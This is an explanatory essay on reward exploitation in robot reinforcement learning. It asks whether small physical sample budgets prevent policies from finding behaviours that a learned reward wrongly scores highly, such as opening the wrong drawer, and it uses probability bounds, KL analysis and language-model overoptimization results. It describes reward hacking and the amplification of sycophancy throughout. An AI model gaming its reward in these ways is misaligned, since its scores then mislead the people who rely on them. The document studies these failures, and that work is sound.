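# Small sample budgets and reward exploitation in real-robot reinforcement learning

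## The claim and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In robotics, the program controls a machine's motors. Engineers have often produced the score by writing a formula by hand or fitting the workspace with extra sensors. Many now use a neural network that scores camera footage of the robot. These networks make mistakes, and a robot in training can learn to get high scores for behaviour that nobody wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking or reward exploitation.

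One hypothesis is that physical robots show less reward exploitation than simulated robots because they make too few attempts to find the behaviours that their reward network wrongly scores highly. This is plausible, and it matters to anyone who treats a hardware run without exploitation as proof that the reward was sound, since a longer run might have ended differently. But the hypothesis combines several claims that could be true or false separately, and a concrete case makes them easier to distinguish.

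### Opening the middle drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to follow the written instruction to open the middle drawer of a chest. The *policy* is the function that takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs an action, which is a movement of the arm. An *episode*, or rollout, is one attempt at the task, starting when the scene is reset. The *reward* is a numerical score for the robot's performance, given either at each time step or once for the whole episode. In *ROBOREWARD*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) describe a single score per episode as the standard choice in many robotic applications.

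In the *update* that follows, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions that led to high reward become more probable. The algorithm searches for the policy that maximizes the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Episodes and updates alternate until the run has used up its *sample budget*, the number of episodes it may collect.

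The task enters that formula only through r, so two kinds of reward need separate names. The *true reward* is the outcome the designer wants, here an open middle drawer. Studies of language models call this the "gold reward". The *proxy reward* is the score that training optimizes. In a simulator, a program can read the true reward from the simulated joint; Luo and colleagues required the drawer to slide out at least 54 mm. Measuring it on a physical robot takes extra sensors or a person watching every attempt, which is why people want a proxy.

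Now suppose the arm opens the upper drawer, so the true reward is zero. Luo and colleagues call this a *wrong-object failure*, meaning that the robot performs the instructed action on an object the instruction did not name, and the task fails. If the proxy reward is still high, the update makes the robot more likely to repeat the mistake.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes perceived from true success, which helps diagnose failed training runs. High perceived success with low true success is reward exploitation. When both are low, the reward was probably too flat or too noisy to teach the task. Such a run is poor evidence that a small sample budget prevents reward exploitation, because the robot learned nothing.

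### How a network comes to score a video

A learned visual reward usually starts from video of people or robots doing tasks properly. The frames don't have to be graded by hand, because frame t of a T-frame demonstration gets the label t/T, so the task counts as half done halfway through the video. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a network, also called Robometer, to reproduce that label. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a relative version, in which a frame j between a start frame i and a goal frame g gets the label |j−i|/|g−i|. Its network predicts a bell curve around this value, and the reward includes a penalty for wide curves, so uncertain predictions receive less reward.

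Both labels assume that progress never reverses. This is roughly true for an expert, but when a robot loses the handle, knocks the chest and tries again, a frame's position in the video is a very poor measure of progress on the task.

Robometer's training therefore has two further parts, success prediction and comparison. For success prediction, the network estimates at each frame whether the task is complete, with the last frame of a demonstration as the positive example and the earlier frames as negatives. For comparison, the network receives two videos and one instruction and picks the video that carries out the instruction better. Comparison makes failed attempts usable because it requires only a ranking of the two videos, not a score for each. A person would struggle to say whether a botched grasp deserves 0.3 or 0.4, but could easily see that a successful attempt is better.

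Failures are scarce, though, because the large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so researchers create failed examples from the successful ones. Lee and colleagues keep a successful video but pair it with an instruction it does not satisfy, or cut the video short before the task is finished. Their model, RoboReward, learns from these examples to grade an episode from 1 to 5. Liang and colleagues also mismatch videos and instructions, and they play segments backwards, so that an opening drawer appears to close. Where Schroeder and colleagues have a simulator, they inject random actions into a demonstration and compute progress from the distances between gripper, object and goal.

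These methods widen the range of failures in the training data. But artificial failures are still made by cutting, reversing or relabelling examples that someone thought of, and the policy being trained will produce failures of its own.

### Why some failures score highly

A *false positive* is a failed episode that the reward model scores as a success or near-success. A *false negative* is a good episode that gets a low score. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) points out that any imperfect reward model makes one kind of error or the other, and argues that false positives do more damage. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for rewards from vision-language models, which are networks that process images and text together.

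*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gave an early explanation of this asymmetry. It used a success classifier, a network that estimates the probability that an image shows the finished task, and took the logarithm of that probability as the reward. The classifier learns from a finite set of images. As the policy changes, it reaches situations outside that set, where the classifier can only extrapolate. Some of those estimates are too low and some too high, and training pushes the policy towards the high ones, so in effect the optimizer searches for false positives.

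Singh and colleagues conclude that a classifier with fixed training data can be exploited unless its negative examples cover the entire space of possible states. Nobody can collect such a set for camera images. To address this, they occasionally showed a person the states with the highest predicted success and asked whether the task was actually done.

Progress models have the same weakness. Ayalew and colleagues note that a policy moves almost at random early in training, so its images look unlike any expert's, and a reward learned only from expert data does not track its progress. *ProgAgent* (2026) describes overconfident rewards on novel states as a common failure. To counter this, both systems lower the scores of the policy's own episodes during training.

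Besides unfamiliar images, failures that resemble success also cause errors. Opening the upper drawer looks much like opening the middle one, because the arm makes the same motion and a drawer ends up further out than before. A network trained to recognise progress at opening drawers will therefore score this failure highly. Most failed attempts move little and score low, so the wrong-object failure scores well above them. Schroeder and colleagues list other recurring errors: a model misses a brief event, an incomplete view leaves an object's state ambiguous, or an object is close to its goal and in line with it but the task is not done.

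A stricter threshold removes some false successes. *VLAW* (2026) counts an episode as a success only if the judging model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, because plain yes-or-no answers were too optimistic. This helps with doubtful cases, but it should help much less when the model gives a failed episode a high probability of success.

### Errors of the reward and errors of the simulator

A simulated robot can also earn undeserved reward through errors in its physics simulator, the program that computes how bodies move and collide. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists wear, the robot's shape and the drop in battery voltage under load among the things that simulators tend to leave out or simplify. The errors can be large. In one case from *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), a can accelerates from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within a single physics step without the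 robot touching it.

That glitch ruined a correct placement, but a policy in training can also benefit from the simulator's mistakes. *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks* (2019) describes policies that change their motor commands very quickly. This behaviour works very well with idealized rigid bodies but can cause destabilizing oscillations on a real arm.

When a simulated arm exploits an error in the simulator's physics, the reward may be flawless, since the arm did what the designer asked. A physical robot cannot exploit that error however long it trains, because its motors and joints do not obey the simulator's equations. But it can exploit errors in the reward model. In the wrong-drawer example, a camera on a real bench would send much the same misleading pictures to the same network.

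This complicates any comparison between the two settings. If simulated runs contain more exploitation, some of the excess may come from inaccurate simulator physics, and that portion isn't evidence about the effect of the number of episodes. A fair test has to check whether each exploitative behaviour would still be possible, and still score highly, on hardware.

*Learned world models*, which are networks that predict what a robot would observe after given actions, count as simulators here because researchers can train policies inside them. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) uses the term *model exploitation* for cases where reinforcement learning finds the region where the simulator is wrong in the policy's favour. A policy that trains in a world model under a learned visual reward can exploit errors in both the model and the reward at once.

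### Why physical episodes are scarce

*A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics* (2019) observes that a robot cannot execute a behaviour faster than real time. A simulator can run as fast as the computer allows, with many copies in parallel. On the test platform in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), which is not a robot arm, 10 million training steps in the full real-world set-up take approximately 19 days, or about six steps a second.

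Each episode needs a starting state, so after a robot opens a drawer, someone has to close it before the next attempt. Resetting can take as much effort as the attempt itself. A few tasks reset themselves. *Physical AI* (2026) describes QT-Opt, a grasping project whose robots dropped each object back into the bin, ready for the next attempt, and checked success using pictures of the bin before and after the grasp. Washing a cup does not reset itself in this way. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treated manual resets and hand-made rewards as the obstacles to remove if robots were to practise on their own.

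Hardware also breaks. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that random exploration on a small walking robot required tightening screws and sometimes replacing motors. The automatic reset detector also occasionally started an episode before the robot was ready. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) designed a four-legged research robot to address breakage, with 3D-printed parts that a newcomer can repair. They still describe physical experiments as having substantially higher overhead, in cost and time, than simulation alone.

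A person usually has to be present during training as well. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call this the "human bottleneck": supervisors who intervene to correct the robot make training safer and faster, but their fatigue and cost limit how long it can continue.

A simulator resets on command, and its motors do not wear out. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that simulated trials are easy to run and repeat but omit some physical effects, while hardware includes those effects but allows few trials. The limits on hardware trials are practical, and more robots, automatic resets or longer experiments would all raise the sample budget. The hypothesis therefore has consequences beyond today's laboratories.

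### The hypothesis as three claims

The *rarity claim* is that exploitable behaviours are rare under the starting policy. The *base rate* of an exploit is how often the starting policy already produces the wrongly rewarded behaviour. One can measure it before training. Luo and colleagues propose a check of this kind, in which one runs the initial policy, labels each episode, and compares the reward model's scores for the different outcomes. If the starting policy opens the upper drawer and scores well in one episode in ten, the rarity claim is false for that robot and that reward, and even a short run will contain many examples for the update to reinforce.

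If the exploit doesn't appear in a hundred episodes, its base rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. How likely the exploit is to appear also depends on where training starts. A policy that begins with random movements rarely opens any drawer, while one that has learned from human demonstrations opens drawers frequently and needs only a small error to open the wrong one.

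The *stopping claim* is that physical training ends before the robot learns these behaviours. A physical run would count against it if the exploit was absent or very rare at the start and common by the end of an ordinary sample budget. A physical run without the exploit is consistent with the claim, but doesn't show that the small budget prevented it. A supervisor may have interrupted the bad episodes, the reward may have come from a well-placed sensor, or the starting policy may have been so good that little was left to learn.

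An exploit's rarity may not be enough to establish the stopping claim, because a rare exploit that scores very highly could spread early. In *SimHack* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on coding tasks, when exploitation set in depended on the training recipe and chance as well as the initial propensity to exploit.

The *growth claim* is that exploitation would increase with more episodes. "Increase" has to mean a larger share of episodes, since a longer run would contain more exploitation even at a constant rate. This share can grow without *overoptimization*, the stage at which proxy reward still rises while true reward falls. For example, a policy can open both the right drawer and the wrong drawer more often as fewer of its attempts open nothing.

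The claim that exploits grow with training would be weakened if a physical run were extended well past its usual end, with the same fixed reward, and the share of exploits stayed flat or fell. This could well happen if real successes score at least as high as the exploit and the policy learns to produce them reliably, because further training is then unlikely to move the policy towards the exploit. No published study appears to have varied the number of physical episodes while holding the reward fixed, so the claim has not been tested directly on hardware, and evidence for or against it has to come from other sources.

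## Theory: what a small number of episodes can prevent

Probability theory is one such source, and it supports part of the hypothesis. Suppose an exploit has base rate p and episodes are independent of one another. One episode avoids the exploit with probability 1 − p, and N episodes all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. So the robot performs the exploit at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

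This section uses 300 episodes as an example of a small budget on a physical robot. For comparison, each simulated training run by Luo and colleagues had 5,040 episodes (40 rounds of 126).

| Base rate of the exploit | Chance of at least one in 20 episodes | In 300 episodes | In 5,040 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 3% | 40% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 26% | 99.4% |
| 0.01 | 18% | 95% | over 99.9% |
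| 0.141 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An exploit that occurs once in a thousand episodes would be missing from about three in four of the short runs and almost none of the long ones, even if both robots had the same policy and reward model. The hypothesis is most convincing for exploits like this. But run length makes a large difference only for exploits with base rates between roughly one in ten thousand and one in a hundred. Much rarer exploits will usually be missed in both settings, and more common ones will appear in both. The wrong-drawer failure is one of the common ones. Luo and colleagues' starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent of episodes, and at that rate a robot has a 95 percent chance of doing so within its first 20 episodes.

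The formula covers only one exploit at a time, but a reward network may have many faults. If twenty different behaviours each have a base rate of 0.001, and no episode contains two of them, then 2 percent of episodes contain an exploit. A run of 300 episodes then has a 99.8 percent chance of including at least one. The risk therefore depends on the combined rate of all the behaviours that the network wrongly scores highly, and nobody knows that rate in advance.

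Episodes may also not be independent. If an exploit works only with a camera position that one laboratory in ten uses, and its base rate there is 1 percent, its average rate across all the laboratories is still 0.001. But the exploit can't occur in the other nine, however long they train, so a 5,040-episode run in a randomly chosen laboratory has about a 10 percent chance of containing it, rather than the 99.4 percent that independence would imply.

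A policy that finds an exploit once may not learn to repeat it. A single exploit among 300 episodes gives the learning algorithm one bad example, perhaps alongside dozens of real successes. How much that example changes the policy depends on how the algorithm uses the scores.

### The most that one selection can do

The simplest way to use scores is best-of-n, which runs the starting policy n times and keeps the episode with the highest proxy reward. The winner can be an exploit only if at least one of the n episodes is. If each episode has probability p of being an exploit, the winner's chance of being one is at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which never exceeds n × p. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) derived the exact distribution of the winner in their paper on *BOND*, a method for training language models to imitate best-of-n selection. Their formula multiplies each outcome's starting probability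 by at most n.

With n = 300, an exploit that starts in one in a thousand episodes can therefore rise to at most 30 percent of episodes, or 26 percent by the tighter formula. It reaches 26 percent only if it scores higher than every other kind of episode. The n-fold limit is useless for the wrong-drawer failure, because 8 × 14.1 percent is more than 100 percent.

Jessica Taylor based a safety proposal on a limit of this kind. Her *quantilizer* ranks the actions in some base distribution, such as the things a person might plausibly do, by expected usefulness, then picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, each action in the top 1 percent becomes 100 times as probable as in the base distribution, and all other actions become impossible. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, states that the expected cost is therefore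 at most 100 times that of the base distribution for q = 0.01, and at most 10 times for q = 0.1. If each exploit counts as a cost of 1, a quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same ceiling as best-of-n.

The guarantee is attractive because it holds whatever errors the utility function contains. But it only limits harm to a multiple of its rate under the base distribution, so it offers little protection from harm that is already common there. *When to use quantilization* argues that people may forget some possible failures when they specify a reward, but should not leave out mistakes that they themselves make frequently. A learned visual reward can violate that assumption. Nobody checked its scores against the mistakes of the policy it would train, and that policy often opened the wrong drawer.

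A small n can even be the right choice. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n starts to lose true reward once n passes a critical threshold, because larger samples are more likely to include the rare responses on which the reward model is badly wrong. This can happen even when the model's average error is low. Suppose a reward model is correct about everything except one exploit with base rate 0.001, which it scores 1 when it should score 0. Its mean squared error on the starting policy's episodes is only 0.001, yet selecting the highest-scoring of 300 episodes returns the exploit about a quarter of the time.

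Limiting the sample does not fully solve the problem, though. Huang and colleagues also proved that, for any selection rule and any number of samples, some combinations of true reward and reward model leave the rule at least ¼√(C × ε²) short of a target policy, such as one that always succeeds. Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error under the starting policy, and C is large when the target relies on behaviour that the starting policy rarely produces. If 1 percent of starting episodes succeed, C is 100 for a policy that produces only those successes. With a mean squared error of 0.001, the shortfall in those cases is at least about 0.08 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues also describe a more cautious selection rule whose performance does not deteriorate as the sample grows, so a small sample is not the only protection.

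### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Researchers who train language models usually express these limits as a distance from the starting policy. The *KL divergence* of a new policy π from the starting policy π₀ is the average of log(π/π₀) over episodes of the new policy. It measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the new policy makes its own behaviour than the starting policy does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

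For best-of-n, the divergence follows from a short calculation. Rank all possible episodes by proxy reward and let u be an episode's position in the ranking, so that an episode at u = 0.9 beats nine in ten of the starting policy's episodes. If ties never happen, the best of n draws has a position of u or lower with probability uⁿ. The winner's position therefore has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, against a density of 1 for a single draw. The divergence is the average of log(n × uⁿ⁻¹) over winners, and since log u averages −1/n for them, the result is

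KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-300 sampling has a KL divergence of 4.7 nats from the initial policy, and best-of-a-million has 12.8, so drawing more than three thousand times as many samples less than triples the divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used 60,000 samples to reach about 10 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. Its simplest counterexample has two equally likely outcomes. Selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n is. The formula is close to the true divergence when every outcome is very unlikely. That should be true of a robot's complete motions, which hardly ever repeat exactly,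 but not of coarse outcomes such as which drawer ends up open.

For those coarse outcomes, a policy must move at least log(1/p) nats before it performs an exploit every time, where p is the exploit's base rate. An exploit with a base rate of one in a thousand requires at least 6.9 nats, but a single selection from 300 can move the policy by at most 4.7. The wrong-drawer failure requires just under 2 nats, about as much as a single selection from 19 can produce.

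A theorem about a different problem, *importance sampling*, gives a similar limit. Importance sampling estimates an average under a target distribution using samples from another distribution, giving more weight to samples that are more likely under the target. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, this takes about exp(KL) samples, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the sampling distribution. With far fewer, the samples that should get most of the weight are probably missing. By this standard, 300 episodes from the starting policy can be used to estimate averages under policies up to about 5.7 nats away, since exp(5.7) is about 300.

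*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates a version of the theorem for rare events. This version uses the divergence between the target distribution restricted to the event and the distribution that supplies the samples. If the event is an exploit and the samples are the starting policy's own episodes, that divergence is log(1/p), and about 1/p episodes are needed. This agrees with the discovery formula, which gives an exploit with small p a 63 percent chance of appearing within 1/p episodes.

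Any protection a small budget gives by keeping a policy near its starting point also limits how much the policy can improve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied a model in which the true rewards of the possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In that model, a divergence of K nats from the starting policy can raise the average true reward by at most σ√(2K). This limit is about 3σ for best-of-300, which has a divergence of 4.7 nats, and about 5σ for best-of-a-million.

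Aouad and colleagues found another limit, which grows with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. Beyond that limit, moving the policy further cannot increase true reward.

### Repeated selection

All of these limits assume that every episode comes from the starting policy, but in reinforcement learning, each batch of episodes after the first comes from an updated policy. According to MIRI, Taylor had already shown that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* later extended quantilization to sequences of decisions.

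Repeated selection can move a policy much further than a single round that uses the same number of episodes. Suppose an algorithm could learn the best-of-30 distribution perfectly, so that each new episode was as good as the best of 30 old ones. Selecting the best of 30 from this new policy would be equivalent to selecting the best of 30 × 30 = 900 from the original. In general, as Sessa and colleagues point out, M rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-nᴹ. Ten rounds of best-of-30 use 300 episodes, the same number as one round of best-of-300, but are equivalent to a single selection from 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, episodes. The divergence from the original policy is about 33 nats instead of 4.7.

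In this idealised process, even an exploit with a base rate of one in a million would spread quickly if it had the highest score. Its probability would rise to 0.003 percent after the first round, 0.09 percent after the second and 2.7 percent after the third. It would exceed 50 percent after the fourth round and be close to 100 percent after the fifth, a total of 150 draws.

No real robot could match the idealised calculation with 150 episodes, because one winner per round is too little data to learn the whole best-of-30 distribution. That would take many winners, each chosen from 30 episodes. In the first round, the chance that the exploit occurs among the 30 episodes is 0.003 percent. If it doesn't occur, the algorithm has no example of it to reinforce, whereas the idealised calculation still raises its probability thirtyfold. Sessa and colleagues' own method uses a small n in each round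 (n = 2, for example) and spreads the selection over many training steps, partly because a large n magnifies errors in estimating how an episode ranks.

The ideal calculation is therefore an upper extreme. A learner that can only copy episodes it has already seen is the opposite extreme. It can't acquire an exploit that never occurs in its data, so the discovery formula limits it even over many rounds. Neural-network policies lie between the two. Learning to pull one handle harder may make them more likely to pull other handles too, including in ways they have not yet tried.

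Repetition also weakens the limit from importance sampling. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that tempering can reduce the divergence to be covered by replacing one large jump between distributions with several smaller ones. Successive batches in reinforcement learning can have much the same effect. No single batch needs to contain episodes from a policy 33 nats away if each contains enough information to move the current policy a few nats in that direction.

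A *dense reward*, which gives a score at every time step, can help a policy reach behaviour it never sampled at the start. Suppose an episode has 100 small movements, each at first equally likely to go towards the upper drawer or away from it. The probability that at least 90 go towards the drawer is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, too low for any robot, physical or simulated, to produce such an episode by chance. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula for binomial distributions, raising the probability for each movement from 50 to 90 percent takes 37 nats, a distance that no sample of complete episodes could cover in one step.

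But if the reward rises slightly with every movement towards the upper drawer, the robot can start learning the exploit before ever completing it. Its first 300 episodes would contain 30,000 movements, about half of them in the rewarded direction, and each update could slightly strengthen its preference for that direction. Learning is easier in this example than on a real arm because the same preference works at every step. A real arm needs different motor commands in different positions, and its reward is noisier. Still, if a behaviour doesn't appear in the first few hundred episodes, that is weak evidence that training can't produce it.

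These distances do not measure the amount of exploitation. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for a comparable effect, and that its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some changes increase the divergence without affecting any reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. So 33 nats of repeated selection need not produce the same amount of exploitation as 33 nats of robot training. How true reward changes as the policy diverges has to be measured.

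### Why common exploits grow first

So far, the argument has been about whether a robot finds an exploit at all. For an exploit that is already common, the more useful question is what happens to it once training starts. There is an exact answer for one standard form of training, in which the designer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The algorithm then looks for the policy π that maximizes

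E[r] − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where E[r] is the average proxy reward under π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define a reweighted version of the starting policy that gives each possible episode τ the probability

π_β(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the starting policy, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β × KL(π‖π_β). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only if π equals π_β, so π_β must be the optimum. This reweighting is the *exponential tilt*. With β = 0.1, an episode that scores 0.3 higher than another gains a factor of exp(3), or about 20, relative to it.

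If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the tilt can't multiply any outcome's probability by more than exp(1/β), or about 148 for β = 0.2. The penalty sets this limit, so it holds however many episodes the robot collects. Best-of-n is also a tilt. Sessa and colleagues showed that, apart from a correction for ties, it is the optimum when the reward is the logarithm of an episode's rank and β = 1/(n − 1). A larger n therefore acts like a weaker penalty.

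When β is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. An outcome with starting probability p then ends up with a probability of approximately

p + p × (mean reward of the outcome − mean reward of all episodes)/β.

Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the average across all episodes. An exploit can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than a real success. If most episodes are clumsy failures with low scores, the average is low, and both successes and exploits can exceed it.

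Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived this condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for language models that learn to agree with users' false beliefs. They also showed that the size of the change is proportional to p(1 − p) times the difference in mean reward between responses with and without the behaviour. Behaviours that are neither very rare nor nearly universal therefore shift the most.

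Luo and colleagues report the numbers needed to apply this to the drawer. They trained against Robometer, which gave the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures a mean score of 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all episodes. At β = 1, the approximation raises the wrong-drawer rate from 14.1 to about 18 percent. An exploit with the same score but a base rate of one in a thousand would also grow by a little under a third, which would add only 0.03 percentage points. A supervisor watching 300 episodes could notice the first change but not the second.

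A policy can learn the common exploit without a long run. In Luo and colleagues' set-up, the first batch of 126 episodes would contain about 18 wrong-drawer failures, which is plenty for the first update to reinforce. The tilt's predictions matched the direction of simulated training for the drawer, although they regard the tilt as a first-order description because training also creates new behaviour.

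A behavior's score should be compared with the average score of the episodes it replaces. On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer opening can replace any other kind of episode, so the overall average is the correct comparison. Luo and colleagues also trained a robot to stack one of two cubes, which the starting policy chose by position. On that task, stacking the wrong cube mainly replaced stacking the right one, so the relevant comparison was between the scores of those two outcomes.

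As optimization gets stronger, exploitation can rise and then fall. Suppose a reward ranks every real success above every wrong-drawer failure, and every wrong-drawer failure above everything else. Luo and colleagues' starting policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of episodes. Best-of-2 selection would raise the share of wrong-drawer failures among the selected episodes from 14.1 to 21 percent, and best-of-4 would raise it to 25 percent, because small samples often contain no success to beat the exploit. The share would fall to 13 percent by best-of-10 and 2 percent by best-of-20. With a reward like this, a small sample budget preserves an exploit that a larger one would nearly eliminate.

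The reverse can happen when a few exploits have extreme scores. Shapira and colleagues note that exponential weights depend increasingly on the highest-scoring cases as optimization becomes stronger. An exploit whose mean reward is below average can therefore become less common at first and dominate later. In a short run, the only sign of this might be an occasional episode with a surprisingly high score.

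### What a run without exploits rules out

If nobody sees an exploit in a physical run, the exploit may not exist, or it may be too rare to have appeared. If an exploit occurs with probability p in each episode, the chance of seeing none in N independent episodes is (1 − p)ᴺ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. A run of N episodes without an exploit therefore excludes, at 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 3/N. For 300 episodes the limit is 1 percent. Excluding a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 episodes without an exploit.

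Evaluations are often smaller than training runs, so they put looser limits on how often an exploit could occur. Luo and colleagues tested policies on a physical arm with 40 trials per training run. If an exploit never appears in 40 trials, its rate could still be 7 percent. Their check before training uses between 120 and 512 episodes, enough to catch a failure as common as the wrong-drawer one. But an exploit with a base rate of one in a thousand would be absent from a 512-episode check about 60 percent of the time, and would then appear about five times in a 5,040-episode training run.

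The rule also assumes that somebody recognises every exploit. If a supervisor catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/N. If the reward model's output determines which episodes count as successes, the limit may be meaningless, because those successes may include exploits.

Finally, the rule assumes a fixed policy, but the policy keeps changing over 300 training episodes. Seeing no exploits therefore limits only their average rate across the run, and the rate could have been rising at the end. The last 20 episodes are the best evidence of what the finished policy does. Even if none of them contains an exploit, the finished policy could still exploit the reward in up to 14 percent of its attempts.

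## Language-model experiments: how true reward falls as optimization continues

Probability theory can bound how far a policy moves, but it can't establish how true reward changes as it does. Most measurements of this change come from language models, which can generate thousands of answers without anyone resetting a robot's workspace.

The standard curves come from Gao and colleagues, who trained language models to follow written instructions. Measuring true reward would have required people to judge a very large number of answers, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and defined its score as the true, or gold, reward. They used this gold model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs written by the starting policy, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels and serve as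 proxies. Finally, they optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and scored the results with the gold model.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, slightly better than the sponge. The curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions.

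### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. With the starting policy's average reward set to zero, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. In the best-of-n formula, a is the initial slope, or the true reward gained per unit of distance while the policy is still close to its start. The proxy's score rises faster than this. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference as an effect of noise, because some of the selected answers score highly only through chance errors in the proxy. The constant b measures how quickly the gain in true reward shrinks as distance grows. They attribute it mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example,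 a proxy trained on answers where longer was better may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. Best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b × d. If one measures distance and gain relative to the peak, both constants drop out, and each method has a single curve:

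| Distance d, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain, best-of-n | Share of the peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | −195% | 0% |

The two methods differ much more in the sampling or training needed to cover these distances. If best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, reaching the peak takes about 147 samples. Losing the whole gain requires doubling d, which quadruples the divergence to 16 nats and takes about 24 million samples. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the formula held that far, a run 2.7 times as long as one that stops at the peak would lose the whole gain.

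This supports the growth claim, at least for reinforcement learning. It suggests that a robot whose true reward is near its peak could do noticeably worse after only two or three times as much training. But the reinforcement learning formula is unreliable for very short runs. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues warn that it probably does not hold near there. The best-of-n formula passed a stricter test, since they chose it using results with up to 1,000 samples and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

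### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peaks in true reward. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy size, while b fell as the proxies grew. A small change in b can move the peak a long way because the peak's position depends on b through an exponent. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

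Policy size had little effect on when gold scores peaked. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, although the larger one started with a higher score and gained less. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for newer models trained against a list of criteria that another model checked. In a medical task, even in the first 25 iterations, a stricter panel rejected about 39 percent of the criteria that a weak checker had newly marked as satisfied. By the end of training, the rejection rate was roughly 25 percentage points higher. This held for three policy sizes. The checker's quality determined whether there was a decline. A policy trained with the weak checker peaked at step 200, while one trained with a strong checker was still improving at the last checkpoint.

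A KL penalty had much the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. It raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given divergence but did not change the gold score there. A simulated run with a strong penalty could therefore resemble a short physical run in this respect, even if it used far more episodes. Gao and colleagues caution that the penalty's effect may depend on their training settings.

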